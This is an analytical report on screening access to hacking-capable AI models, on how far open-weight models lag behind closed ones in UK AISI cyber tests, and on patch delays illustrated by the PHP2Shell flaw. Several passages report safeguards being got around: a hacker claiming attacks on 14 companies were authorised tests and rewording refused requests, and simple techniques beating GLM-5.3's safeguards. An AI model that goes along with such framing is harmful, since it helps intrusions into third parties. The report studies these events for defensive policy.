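Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 50 of them are malicious. If a check stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 10% of the honest ones, it admits 5 malicious applicants and turns away 995 honest ones.

The check works very well by one measure, cutting the share of malicious people from one in 200 applicants to about one in 1,800 of those admitted. But it turns away 22 honest people for every malicious one it stops. The check is equally likely to misjudge an honest applicant and a malicious one, so it rejects more honest people only because nearly all applicants are honest.

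The company could add a second check, or let people who fail try again. The table gives average results if the second decision has the same error rates as the first and doesn't depend on it.

| Policy | Malicious applicants admitted | Honest applicants refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 50 | 0 |
| One check, with a second try for those who fail | 9.5 | 99.5 |
| One check | 5 | 995 |
| Two checks, both of which applicants must pass | 0.5 | 1,890.5 |

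If each honest defender would prevent $10,000 of damage with access, one check costs $9.95 million in lost protection. It stops 45 malicious people, so it is worth having if each would have done more than about $221,000 of damage. The second check costs another $8.96 million and stops only 4.5 more people, so each of them would have to do about $2 million of damage to justify it.

For access to a model that can test attacks on power grids, $2 million is a low threshold, and two or more checks are sensible. For Defense Access, even $221,000 may be too high a threshold. Only damage the attacker could not otherwise have done counts, and an attacker with a good open-weight model may gain very little from a version that still blocks most attacks. Wrong refusals therefore probably do more harm than wrong admissions in the lower tiers, and less in the top one.

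The result also depends on how many malicious people apply, which a company can't know because it can count the people it refuses but not the malicious applicants it admits. If there were 5 malicious applicants instead of 50, one check would stop 4.5 of them and turn away about 1,000 honest people. To justify the check, each malicious applicant it stopped would have to be someone who would otherwise have caused $2.2 million in damage. A company that sees hardly any misuse may have an excellent check or hardly any malicious applicants, and it should ease the check only if the reason is that few malicious people apply.

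The table shows that a second try admits almost 900 more honest applicants and 4.5 more malicious ones, but this assumes that the two decisions are independent, which they are not in practice. An honest researcher without a certificate will fail twice for the same reason. A rejected criminal can come back under another name with better documents, and after seven independent tries would have a 52% chance of getting in. A second try works best if a person reviews the case and the applicant can offer a different kind of evidence.

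Averages also hide how much applicants differ. Refusing the only maintainer of a program that runs on millions of machines could do more harm than refusing a hundred consultants. Malicious applicants may range from a teenager showing off to someone working for a ransomware gang.

A company can also reduce the harm from each mistake instead of the number of mistakes. Anthropic gives applicants for higher tiers a lower tier while they wait, if they qualify for it. It aims to decide on Defense Access in two days, but high demand makes Red Team Access decisions take longer than its two-week target. Monitoring and the ability to cut off a login reduce the harm from admitting the wrong people.

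Screening does nothing about people who never apply, and there has already been unauthorised use of Mythos Preview.

### The defenders left out

Some honest applicants are more likely than others to be wrongly refused. A bank already has audit certificates, a registered office and a legal department, while a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have none of these.

Anthropic says it may also refuse an organisation because of the legal environment where it operates, or because of the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel the organisation to give access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These worries are reasonable, but they count against an honest hospital in a country with an intrusive government, however good the hospital's own security is.

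Ee and Kraprayoon note that the first Glasswing group consisted mostly of large American firms, although many of the systems the world depends on are elsewhere. They add that OpenAI has proposed extending its programme to democratic allies over time. This would help a poorer country only if Washington and OpenAI regarded it as a democratic ally.

After the June expansion, a researcher quoted in IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings* called it "a huge, open question" how much people and organisations with fewer resources would benefit. The October rules partly address this by letting open-source maintainers and independent researchers apply for Defense Access as individuals, but those admitted still have to pay. Once their credits ran out, Glasswing members paid Anthropic $25 per million tokens that Mythos Preview read and $125 per million it wrote. At those prices, a search that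 reads 100 million tokens and writes 10 million costs $3,750, which is a lot for someone who gives their software away.

#### Money and free scans

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion for subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships, to help protect essential services in the United States and abroad. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source developers, paid in credits for its own models.

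Credits cost the giver less than cash and tie the recipient to the giver's products. They help a maintainer who has time but no budget, but they give a maintainer who is short of time more reports to read.

Free scanning helps a little more than credits because the maintainer doesn't have to run the model. Anthropic (2026) introduced regular free scans for open-source projects in October, and a programme that sends engineers to help the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport. The engineers are probably more useful to a water utility than credits would be.

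Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to do much more of this. Governments would first decide which defenders need help most, starting with energy, water, transport, communications and the software that many industries share. They would then pay for tools that suit these organisations. The US health research agency ARPA-H is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospitals, and one team is building a digital copy of a hospital to test them on. Governments would also place engineers inside organisations that can't hire their own, perhaps through a national service scheme like AmeriCorps.

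Most of this does not require giving more people access to a restricted model, so it is compatible with strict screening. But it is slow, because training skilled staff could take years.

#### Letting one firm serve many

Small organisations could get help sooner from a security firm that already has access. Under Anthropic's rules for managed services, the firm's staff run the model on the client's systems. The client can't give the model instructions or see its raw answers, and receives only finished work, such as a list of flaws or repaired code. Anthropic must approve each service separately and aims to do so in about a week. Since October it has also accepted applications for defensive products that customers can use without directing the model. In August, OpenAI began letting companies such as IBM, Cisco and Accenture build its models into their products and services.

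If one firm handles security for 500 clinics, the developer vets one applicant instead of 500, and that applicant has the certificates and staff that the clinics lack. This seems the best remedy for organisations too small to run a model safely. A clinic that cannot afford the firm still gets nothing, so subsidies would do more good if clinics could spend them on such services. The firm also becomes a very attractive target, because someone who breaks into it or takes a job there under false pretences could reach the systems of all 500 clinics at once.

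## Measuring how long the head start lasts

Vetting applicants protects people only while those who fail cannot get an equally good model elsewhere. For most of them, the alternative is an open-weight model, so the usual estimate of the defenders' head start is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

### How to measure the lag

The method is to find the first closed model that scored at least as well on a test as a given open-weight model, then count the time between the two releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index of general ability. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because it increases by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, at which point it falls.

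Both figures measure past delays. A defender who gets a new model today wants to know how long open-weight models will take to match it, and nobody can measure that in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, from the team behind an AI test called WeirdML, measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing the same. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek-R1 passed several scores that OpenAI's o1-preview had been the first closed model to pass 4.3 months earlier. The delay is still unknown for scores that no open-weight model has passed, and these probably include the ones that require the hardest abilities to copy.

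Extending a trend line doesn't solve this. In June, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) projected from the shrinking lag on one general index that it would reach zero around December 3, 2026. Dborin distrusted the result because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. On December 3, Raschka found the 93-day lag on another index from the same testing firm.

### The UK tests of hacking ability

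The most detailed public measurements for hacking come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with earlier closed models.

The first test used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. AISI rated 18 of the tasks as suitable for technical people without much security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years of experience. Models got five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. V4 Pro matched a model from five months earlier.

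AISI also used "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released a little under seven months earlier. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

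AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate slightly understates the lag of V4 Pro, which did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even then. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few cyber ranges. Those results are also hard to interpret, because a model that stalls may lack the skill for the next step or may have lost track of a long task. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

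The open-weight models were also much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices:

| What AISI paid for | Closed model | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4 Pro: $0.28 |
| One 100-million-token run on a range | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46; V4 Pro: $1.19 |

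With $1,000, an attacker could buy 80 solved tasks from Opus 4.5 or about 3,600 from V4 Pro. So when an ability reaches open-weight models a few months later, attackers may be able to use it on far more targets than the first users could afford. This applies only to tasks that the cheaper model can do reliably.

### After the jump of spring 2026

AISI warned that its July result did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. At first they did not. In late July, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested whether Kimi K3 could turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into exploits. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, while the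 most capable closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the attack in one run out of ten.

Open-weight models had come much closer by autumn. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165). Mantell and Stewart put the lag at six to seven months but caution that some scores come from only a few tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between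 64% and 100% of the time.

In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, the comparison is with a closed model from June. AISI used three new ranges with stronger security, and Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results:

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
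| Company network with antivirus on every machine, attacker already inside | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 |
| Better-protected network, attacker starts outside without a password | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Network with no known weakness | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so AISI thinks the lag has "broadly held". But three successes in only ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI also left out exploit development, where Kimi K3 had been far behind. The lag there may be longer, since Moonshot filtered cyberattack material out of K3.1 Pro's training data.

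### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because of the end date used. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months counts back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already some weeks old. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced the model on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. Measured to the end of August, GLM-5.3's lag behind the March and April models was about four to six months, close to AISI's figure.

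The estimates also measure different abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was similar to a December model overall but to a February model at hacking. Its lag was therefore six months overall but four months at hacking. The hacking lag is probably shorter because hacking depends so much on programming. Interconnects' April 2026 blog post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* points out that developers can train models to program using public code, while skills such as medicine or law are harder to learn from public data.

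In April, CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind in general ability, while Epoch AI puts the average lag for the best open-weight models since January at four months. The choice of test probably accounts for some of the difference. The WeirdML team found a lag of 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily obtain. Developers of open-weight models may be training on public test questions or very similar ones. But the private figure could be too high, because testers often keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through other hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work slightly worse.

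For someone granting access, the lag that matters is in the dangerous ability itself, counted from the day defenders got the model. Anthropic's first partners got Mythos Preview in April. Their head start lasted nearly five months if GLM-5.3 counts as an equivalent, and about seven if only Kimi K3.1 Pro does. The organisations that joined in June had about two months less. Those that applied under the October rules had no head start over GLM-5.3, though they could get newer models that were still ahead of it.

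### What the lag leaves out

Companies can use their models before releasing them, and so can governments with their own laboratories. A state that trains an equivalent model has no reason to publish its scores. The lag of open-weight models is therefore a reasonable guide to what criminals can get, but a poor guide to what a hostile state has.

Skilled people can also get more from an older model than its score suggests. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, describes how the security researcher Niels Provos reproduced some of Mythos's findings with two older Claude models and a "harness", software that gives a model tools, a memory and a place to run code. An attacker who can build a good harness may catch up with defenders before any open-weight model matches the closed one.

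Safeguards matter because testers usually switch them off in closed models, while the public cannot. If the safeguards hold, a criminal gets little from a closed model and has to wait for an open-weight one, but if they fail, the wait ends the day the closed model is released to the public. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a not very skilled hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker told the models that the attacks were authorised tests. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged ten violations, and the hacker got round each by rewording the request.

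### What sets the length

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) gives the basic theory. The cost of training a model to a given level keeps falling because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. As a result, more developers can afford that level (the "access effect"), and every developer gets a better model for the same money (the "performance effect"). The richest developers therefore tend to reach new abilities first and can stay ahead even while older abilities spread.

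A simple calculation shows how this produces a lag. Suppose the cost of reaching a given level falls to a quarter every year and the leader spends twice as much on training as its nearest follower. The follower can afford the leader's model when the price has halved, which takes six months. If the leader spends four times as much, the follower needs a year. In general,

lag in years = log(leader's spending ÷ follower's spending) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost).

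If the yearly fall were 16-fold instead of fourfold, the same twofold difference in spending would give a lag of only three months. The head start is therefore shorter in a faster-moving field, unless the leader's spending advantage also grows.

The formula assumes that the follower learns better training methods as soon as the leader does. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a reason to doubt this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He writes that better methods, rather than more computing, have dominated recent gains. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If methods matter that much, a leader that keeps them secret can stay ahead of a rival with just as many chips. Once they leak or someone rediscovers them, the rival can catch up without an enormous data centre. Kaplan still calls computing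 power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably in part because researchers need it to try out new methods.

Followers can also learn from the leader's products through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had made GLM-5.2 this way from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be a poor way to pass on hacking skills. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's public answers would contain few examples of such work for another model to be trained on. That would explain why Kimi K3 did well on ordinary benchmarks but badly at exploits. If so, safeguards on public models also lengthen the head start, but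 GLM-5.3's exploits a few weeks later suggest that they add little time.

#### Chips and the pace of Chinese releases

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so American chip policy affects the lag too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese developers have made up some of the difference by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule has since November 19 required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

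A longer wait between releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. Suppose Moonshot always releases a model that is three months behind. If it releases one every six months, the lag grows from three months to nine before the next model arrives, and averages six. If it releases one every twelve months, the lag grows from three months to fifteen, and averages nine. Defenders would gain three months on average, provided no other company released a comparable model in the meantime.

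They would also lose a fallback for requests that closed models block. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, safeguards on the closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help with its investigation, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Aspen Digital.

### Computing power as a limit on malicious actors

Training a leading model costs far more than an ordinary criminal can afford. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 70 million hours to do the 10²⁶ operations required. At $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, not counting failed experiments. Criminals therefore have to wait for someone else to publish a model, so a handful of companies largely decide when the head start over criminals ends.

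Running a published model is much cheaper. In April, Interconnects guessed that a model the size of Mythos would need roughly 100 Nvidia H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day. Most teenagers couldn't afford that, but a successful ransomware gang could. The guess also assumes a whole private system, whereas customers of a hosting service share the chips. AISI paid only about $42 for each successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If failed attempts cost the same, one success costs about $140 with failures included on the easier of the two ranges it solved, and $420 on the harder one. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox at about $1,000 each.

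At these prices, computing power limits how many targets a criminal can attack more than whether they can attack at all. A hosting company could still notice the attacks and close the account. To avoid that risk, the criminal has to rent or buy the chips, at closer to Interconnects' price.

### Theft

A thief who copies a model's weights can use it without the budget or methods needed to train it, so defenders' head start over that thief ends at once, however far behind other developers are. If the theft happens before defenders get the model, the thief has the head start. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

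Suppose rivals need six months to catch up, and each month there is a 5% chance that someone steals the weights. The average head start falls only slightly, to about 5.3 months. But the chance of a theft within the six months is 26%, so a repair plan that needs the whole period will fail about one time in four. Defenders may not know it has failed, since a spy agency that steals a model will keep quiet about it.

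### Whether a few months are worth having

Uren thinks trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". In Uren's view, routine hacking no longer needs the best models, and governments should prepare for a time when everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. Uren therefore wants them to spend less effort on restrictions and more on improving security.

Helen Toner starts from the same facts in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) but sees more value in the delay. Toner calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants society to use it to prepare. Trying to stop the spread permanently would require ever more intrusive controls as training costs fall. The Interconnects post, written by a supporter of open-weight models, calls a delay of 6 to 18 months "a total blessing".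 The measured lag for hacking is now 6 months or less.

The evidence since June supports part of each view. Uren was right that restriction would not hold for long, since an open-weight model matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges within five months. But not everyone can run that model on their own computer yet. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes it as a "3T-class" model, which suggests about three trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory. The delay also kept a real ability from many people, since in July the best open-weight model completed none of the 41 Chrome exploits.

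It is harder to say how much of that benefit came from restricting access. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that its launch caused no catastrophe. OpenAI had released it with safeguards, and vetted defenders could get a version that refused fewer requests. This suggests that a company can sometimes preserve most of the defenders' head start while releasing the model to the public, as long as the safeguards hold and the weights stay private.

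Each new closed model also gives defenders another head start. In every run they completed, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into the network with no known weakness, according to Faisal, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 failed every attempt. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027. Organisations that are safe from Kimi K3.1 Pro but not from Astra have until then to improve their defences, or less time if someone steals Astra's weights.

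## Turning the head start into repaired systems

To turn a head start into protection, people have to find a flaw, check that it is real, report it, write a repair, release it and install it on each computer. AI has made finding flaws much faster but has done little to speed up installation, so unfinished work builds up between those two steps.

### One flaw, from discovery to installation

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026, PHP's developers fixed two related flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on some servers without a password. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives the history of the main flaw.

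The first signs appeared in 2024, when a developer repairing a separate problem found by an outside audit noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory if a request ran out of memory at the wrong moment. Nobody could show how an attacker would use this. Every possible repair had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many extensions that other people maintain. The security team, which worked by consensus, could not agree on one, and stopped and restarted the work for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

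On July 30, 2026, the security company Calif began a new audit as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. Twelve days later, a Calif researcher reported a way to take over a server using the flaw. OpenAI reported the same cause that day, and the cloud security company Wiz reported more ways to attack it on August 24. *Is this the new cyber normal?*, by the software developer Silcock (2026), reports that Calif and Wiz both used leading closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. The PHP team had partly known about the flaw for two years, and the AI-assisted work ended the argument about whether to repair it by showing that it was dangerous.

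AI also helps the PHP team check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. The team needs this help partly because AI has multiplied the number of reports it receives. Between July 1 and mid-October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

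The team released the fix 71 days after Calif reported the flaws. It had given the fix in advance to companies that distribute PHP so they could have updates ready on October 22. Two days before that date, the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The team moved the release a day earlier. The Foundation says another security company, Chainguard, then published software containing the fix hours before the release, so attackers could study it while most users had nothing to install. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's questions (*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, 2026).

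Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaw four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The attacker may have found the flaw independently or heard about it from one of the many people involved in the repair. Either way, defenders were the only ones who knew about the flaw for at most 67 days after Calif's report.

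The last step, installation, is the slowest. InfoQ describes operators spending the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had arrived. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them using versions that no longer receive updates. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems may never get a patch.

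### Glasswing's findings and repairs

Project Glasswing shows the same pattern on a much larger scale. By May 22, six weeks after launch, Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table covers serious flaws (those rated high or critical).

| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Serious by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by outside security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
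| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) |
| Disclosed to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include some that Anthropic reported without checking, because the maintainers had asked for reports straight away. Anthropic had yet to disclose another 827 confirmed flaws.

Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. The figure is low partly because most of the reports were recent and maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw. Anthropic also thinks it missed some unannounced repairs. But it accepts that its reports were adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem", and some maintainers asked it to slow down.

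On average, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch. At that rate, a maintainer who repairs one flaw at a time can finish six within the 90-day deadline. At the confirmation rates in the table, the scans had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, or at most four per project on average. Most projects could cope with that, but those with many more flaws than average, or with a maintainer who has only a few hours a week, would struggle.

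Companies that repair their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Those 2,100 flaws may have been less serious, and Anthropic did not say how many others the customers found but left unpatched. Still, organisations with programmers and a public model repaired many more flaws than volunteers did with help from a restricted one. To get more systems repaired, paying for maintainers' time could be a better use of money than giving more people access to a stronger model.

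Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026), and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more between April and October. More than 33,000 of the total have been rated high or critical so far. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because the numbers come from a survey of a limited number of partners.

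Reuters gives no number for repairs, so these figures don't show what share of the 129,000 is still a threat. The open-source figure suggests that checking is still slow. By May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws of all severities. If the 5,500 are the ones people have since verified, they are less than a quarter of that list.

### The patch gap experiment

Before AI, working out an attack from a published fix took a lot of time and skill, which gave users some protection during the patch gap. Epoch AI tested how much of that protection remains, and *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises the results.

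Firefox is open source, so anyone can see a fix in its code before Mozilla ships it to users. The researchers imitated an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. For each Firefox version, they gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to build an exploit in an offline environment, using only information that was public when that version came out.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, each time producing a web page that could read files from any visitor's computer. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Neither the model's safeguards nor those of the companies hosting it blocked the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, and a criminal could give the same description.

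A criminal would have to spend more than $1,000 at first. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building the environment, though a criminal could spread that cost over many attacks. Ament and colleagues spent about as much on Chrome without breaking into it. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, previously unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it, and Mozilla fixed it on October 27, which should make similar attacks harder. A real attacker would also have to get people to visit the page.

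Keeping source code secret offers limited protection. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. It did almost as well with Windows, whose source code is not public, building 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of the system.

Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until release and release them faster. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. A fix published at a random time waits three and a half days on average for the next weekly release, while GLM-5.3 needed two days at most. Keeping fixes private is harder for open-source projects, where volunteers review each other's work in public.

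#### When a fix does harm

The experiment also means that releasing a fix can leave users worse off if they install it slowly. Suppose users take four months on average to install a fix, and attackers can use the flaw as soon as the fix is released. The average user is then exposed to attack for 3.8 months of the first year. If the developer instead neither discloses nor fixes the flaw, and attackers have a 1% chance each month of discovering it themselves, the average exposure is 0.7 months. If that monthly chance is 10%, the average exposure is 5 months, and releasing the fix is better.

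This example makes publishing look worse than it is, because attackers don't exploit every fix and silence gets more dangerous in later years. It also shows why automatic updates matter. If users install the fix within a week on average, publishing it exposes them for only about a week, which is better than silence even when attackers have a 1% chance of finding the flaw each month.

### How much a head start can protect

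The same reasoning gives a rough idea of what a head start is worth. Suppose attackers get an equivalent model after L months, defenders need d months before users can start installing repairs, and users then take T months on average. If an equal proportion of the remaining users installs the repair in each month, the share protected when the head start ends is

1 − exp(−(L − d)/T).

Suppose defenders have a head start of six months, roughly what recent estimates for hacking suggest. If a repair takes two months to become available, slightly less than PHP needed, users have four months to install it. If they take four months on average, 63% are protected in time, but only 28% are if they take an average of twelve.

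| Average installation time | Six-month head start, two-month delay | Six-month head start, one-month delay | Twelve-month head start, two-month delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 98% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 4 months | 63% | 71% | 92% |
| 12 months | 28% | 34% | 57% |

The formula depends only on the difference between L and d, so starting repairs a month earlier protects exactly as many people as extending the head start by a month. Starting repairs earlier is also much easier to arrange. The PHP team has begun changing its rules so that a majority can decide on a fix, but defenders cannot control when a Chinese company publishes its next model.

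Faster installation helps even more when users are slow. With a two-month delay, defenders would need a head start of about 11 months to protect 90% of users if installation takes four months on average, and nearly 30 months if it takes twelve. No recent estimate of the head start is close to 30 months.

Even these figures are probably too optimistic. The formula assumes that many users update early and fewer do so later. But in data on several older flaws examined by SANS ISC, which monitors internet threats, the number of vulnerable systems fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off. The occasional sharp drops came from owners retiring old machines, not from a burst of patching. With a straight-line decline and the same average installation times, the 63% becomes 50% and the 28% becomes 17%.

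Some users never install the repair. If half of all users don't, as Cisco's researchers feared for PHP, the original figures fall to 32% and 14%, and no head start can protect more than half of users.

The formula also describes attackers who have to find the flaw themselves. An attacker with a model like GLM-5.3 can instead start from the published fix. If users take an average of four months to install the fix, 98% of them are still exposed two days after publication, when such an attacker may have a working exploit.

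### Why some organisations stay exposed

Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that most writing about offence and defence assumes that defenders will respond to a growing threat. Large technology companies do, but many others, which they call "trailing-edge organizations", rely on old software, employ few security staff and are slow to install patches. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor login, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

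This neglect has often been a reasonable gamble. Vulnerable companies far outnumber skilled criminals, so a company with little worth stealing could expect criminals to leave it alone. And when a company loses its customers' data, the customers suffer much of the harm.

Cheaper attacks change this calculation. Suppose attacking a small firm takes $5,000 of a skilled criminal's time and has a one in ten chance of bringing in $20,000. The expected revenue is $2,000, so the criminal would lose $3,000 on average, and the firm is safe however bad its security is. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same attack makes an expected profit of $1,500, so the firm becomes worth attacking even though its security hasn't changed. Murphy and Stone expect such firms to invest more in security, but probably only after they have suffered serious damage.

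Even organisations that want to install fixes can find themselves unable to. The October fixes cover PHP 8.2 and later. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* found that only 30% of the WordPress websites it examined used a current PHP patch, and more than 20% used PHP 7.4, which has had no support since November 2022. Owners of those older sites have to upgrade to a newer version of PHP to get the fixes, which may break the site, and they may not know anyone who could repair it.

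PHP also runs inside products whose owners have never heard of it. The security analyst Sanabria mentions a 12-year-old home router and various business appliances, and considers them low risk as long as people cannot reach them from outside networks. The owner of such a device usually has to wait for an update from its maker, which may have stopped producing them years ago.

For these organisations, blocking attacks may be more realistic than repairing the software. A provider can switch on a "virtual patch", a rule that recognises and blocks requests that try to use a flaw, for thousands of customers at once without touching their software. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that the security company had one working 3 hours and 47 minutes before PHP released its fix. Attackers may find requests that the rule doesn't recognise, so the software still needs to be repaired.

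### "Black October"

PHP2Shell was the best known of a wave of serious vulnerabilities that people began calling "Black October". GitLab, which programmers use to store and manage code, had two flaws with the highest possible severity rating that month. The October 12 fixes did not cover the second flaw, so administrators had to update again, according to eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026). The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that it affected versions going back 12 years. Silcock's list also includes bugs in the hosting service Railway, in LiteLLM, which connects programs to AI models, and in musl, a basic component of some Linux systems.

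#### The documented harm

The most visible harm came from precautionary shutdowns. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on October 21, according to Greig. Silcock mentions the Wikimedia Foundation, parts of the British government and Japanese banking systems among those affected. Many owners evidently preferred losing their website for a day to running it unrepaired.

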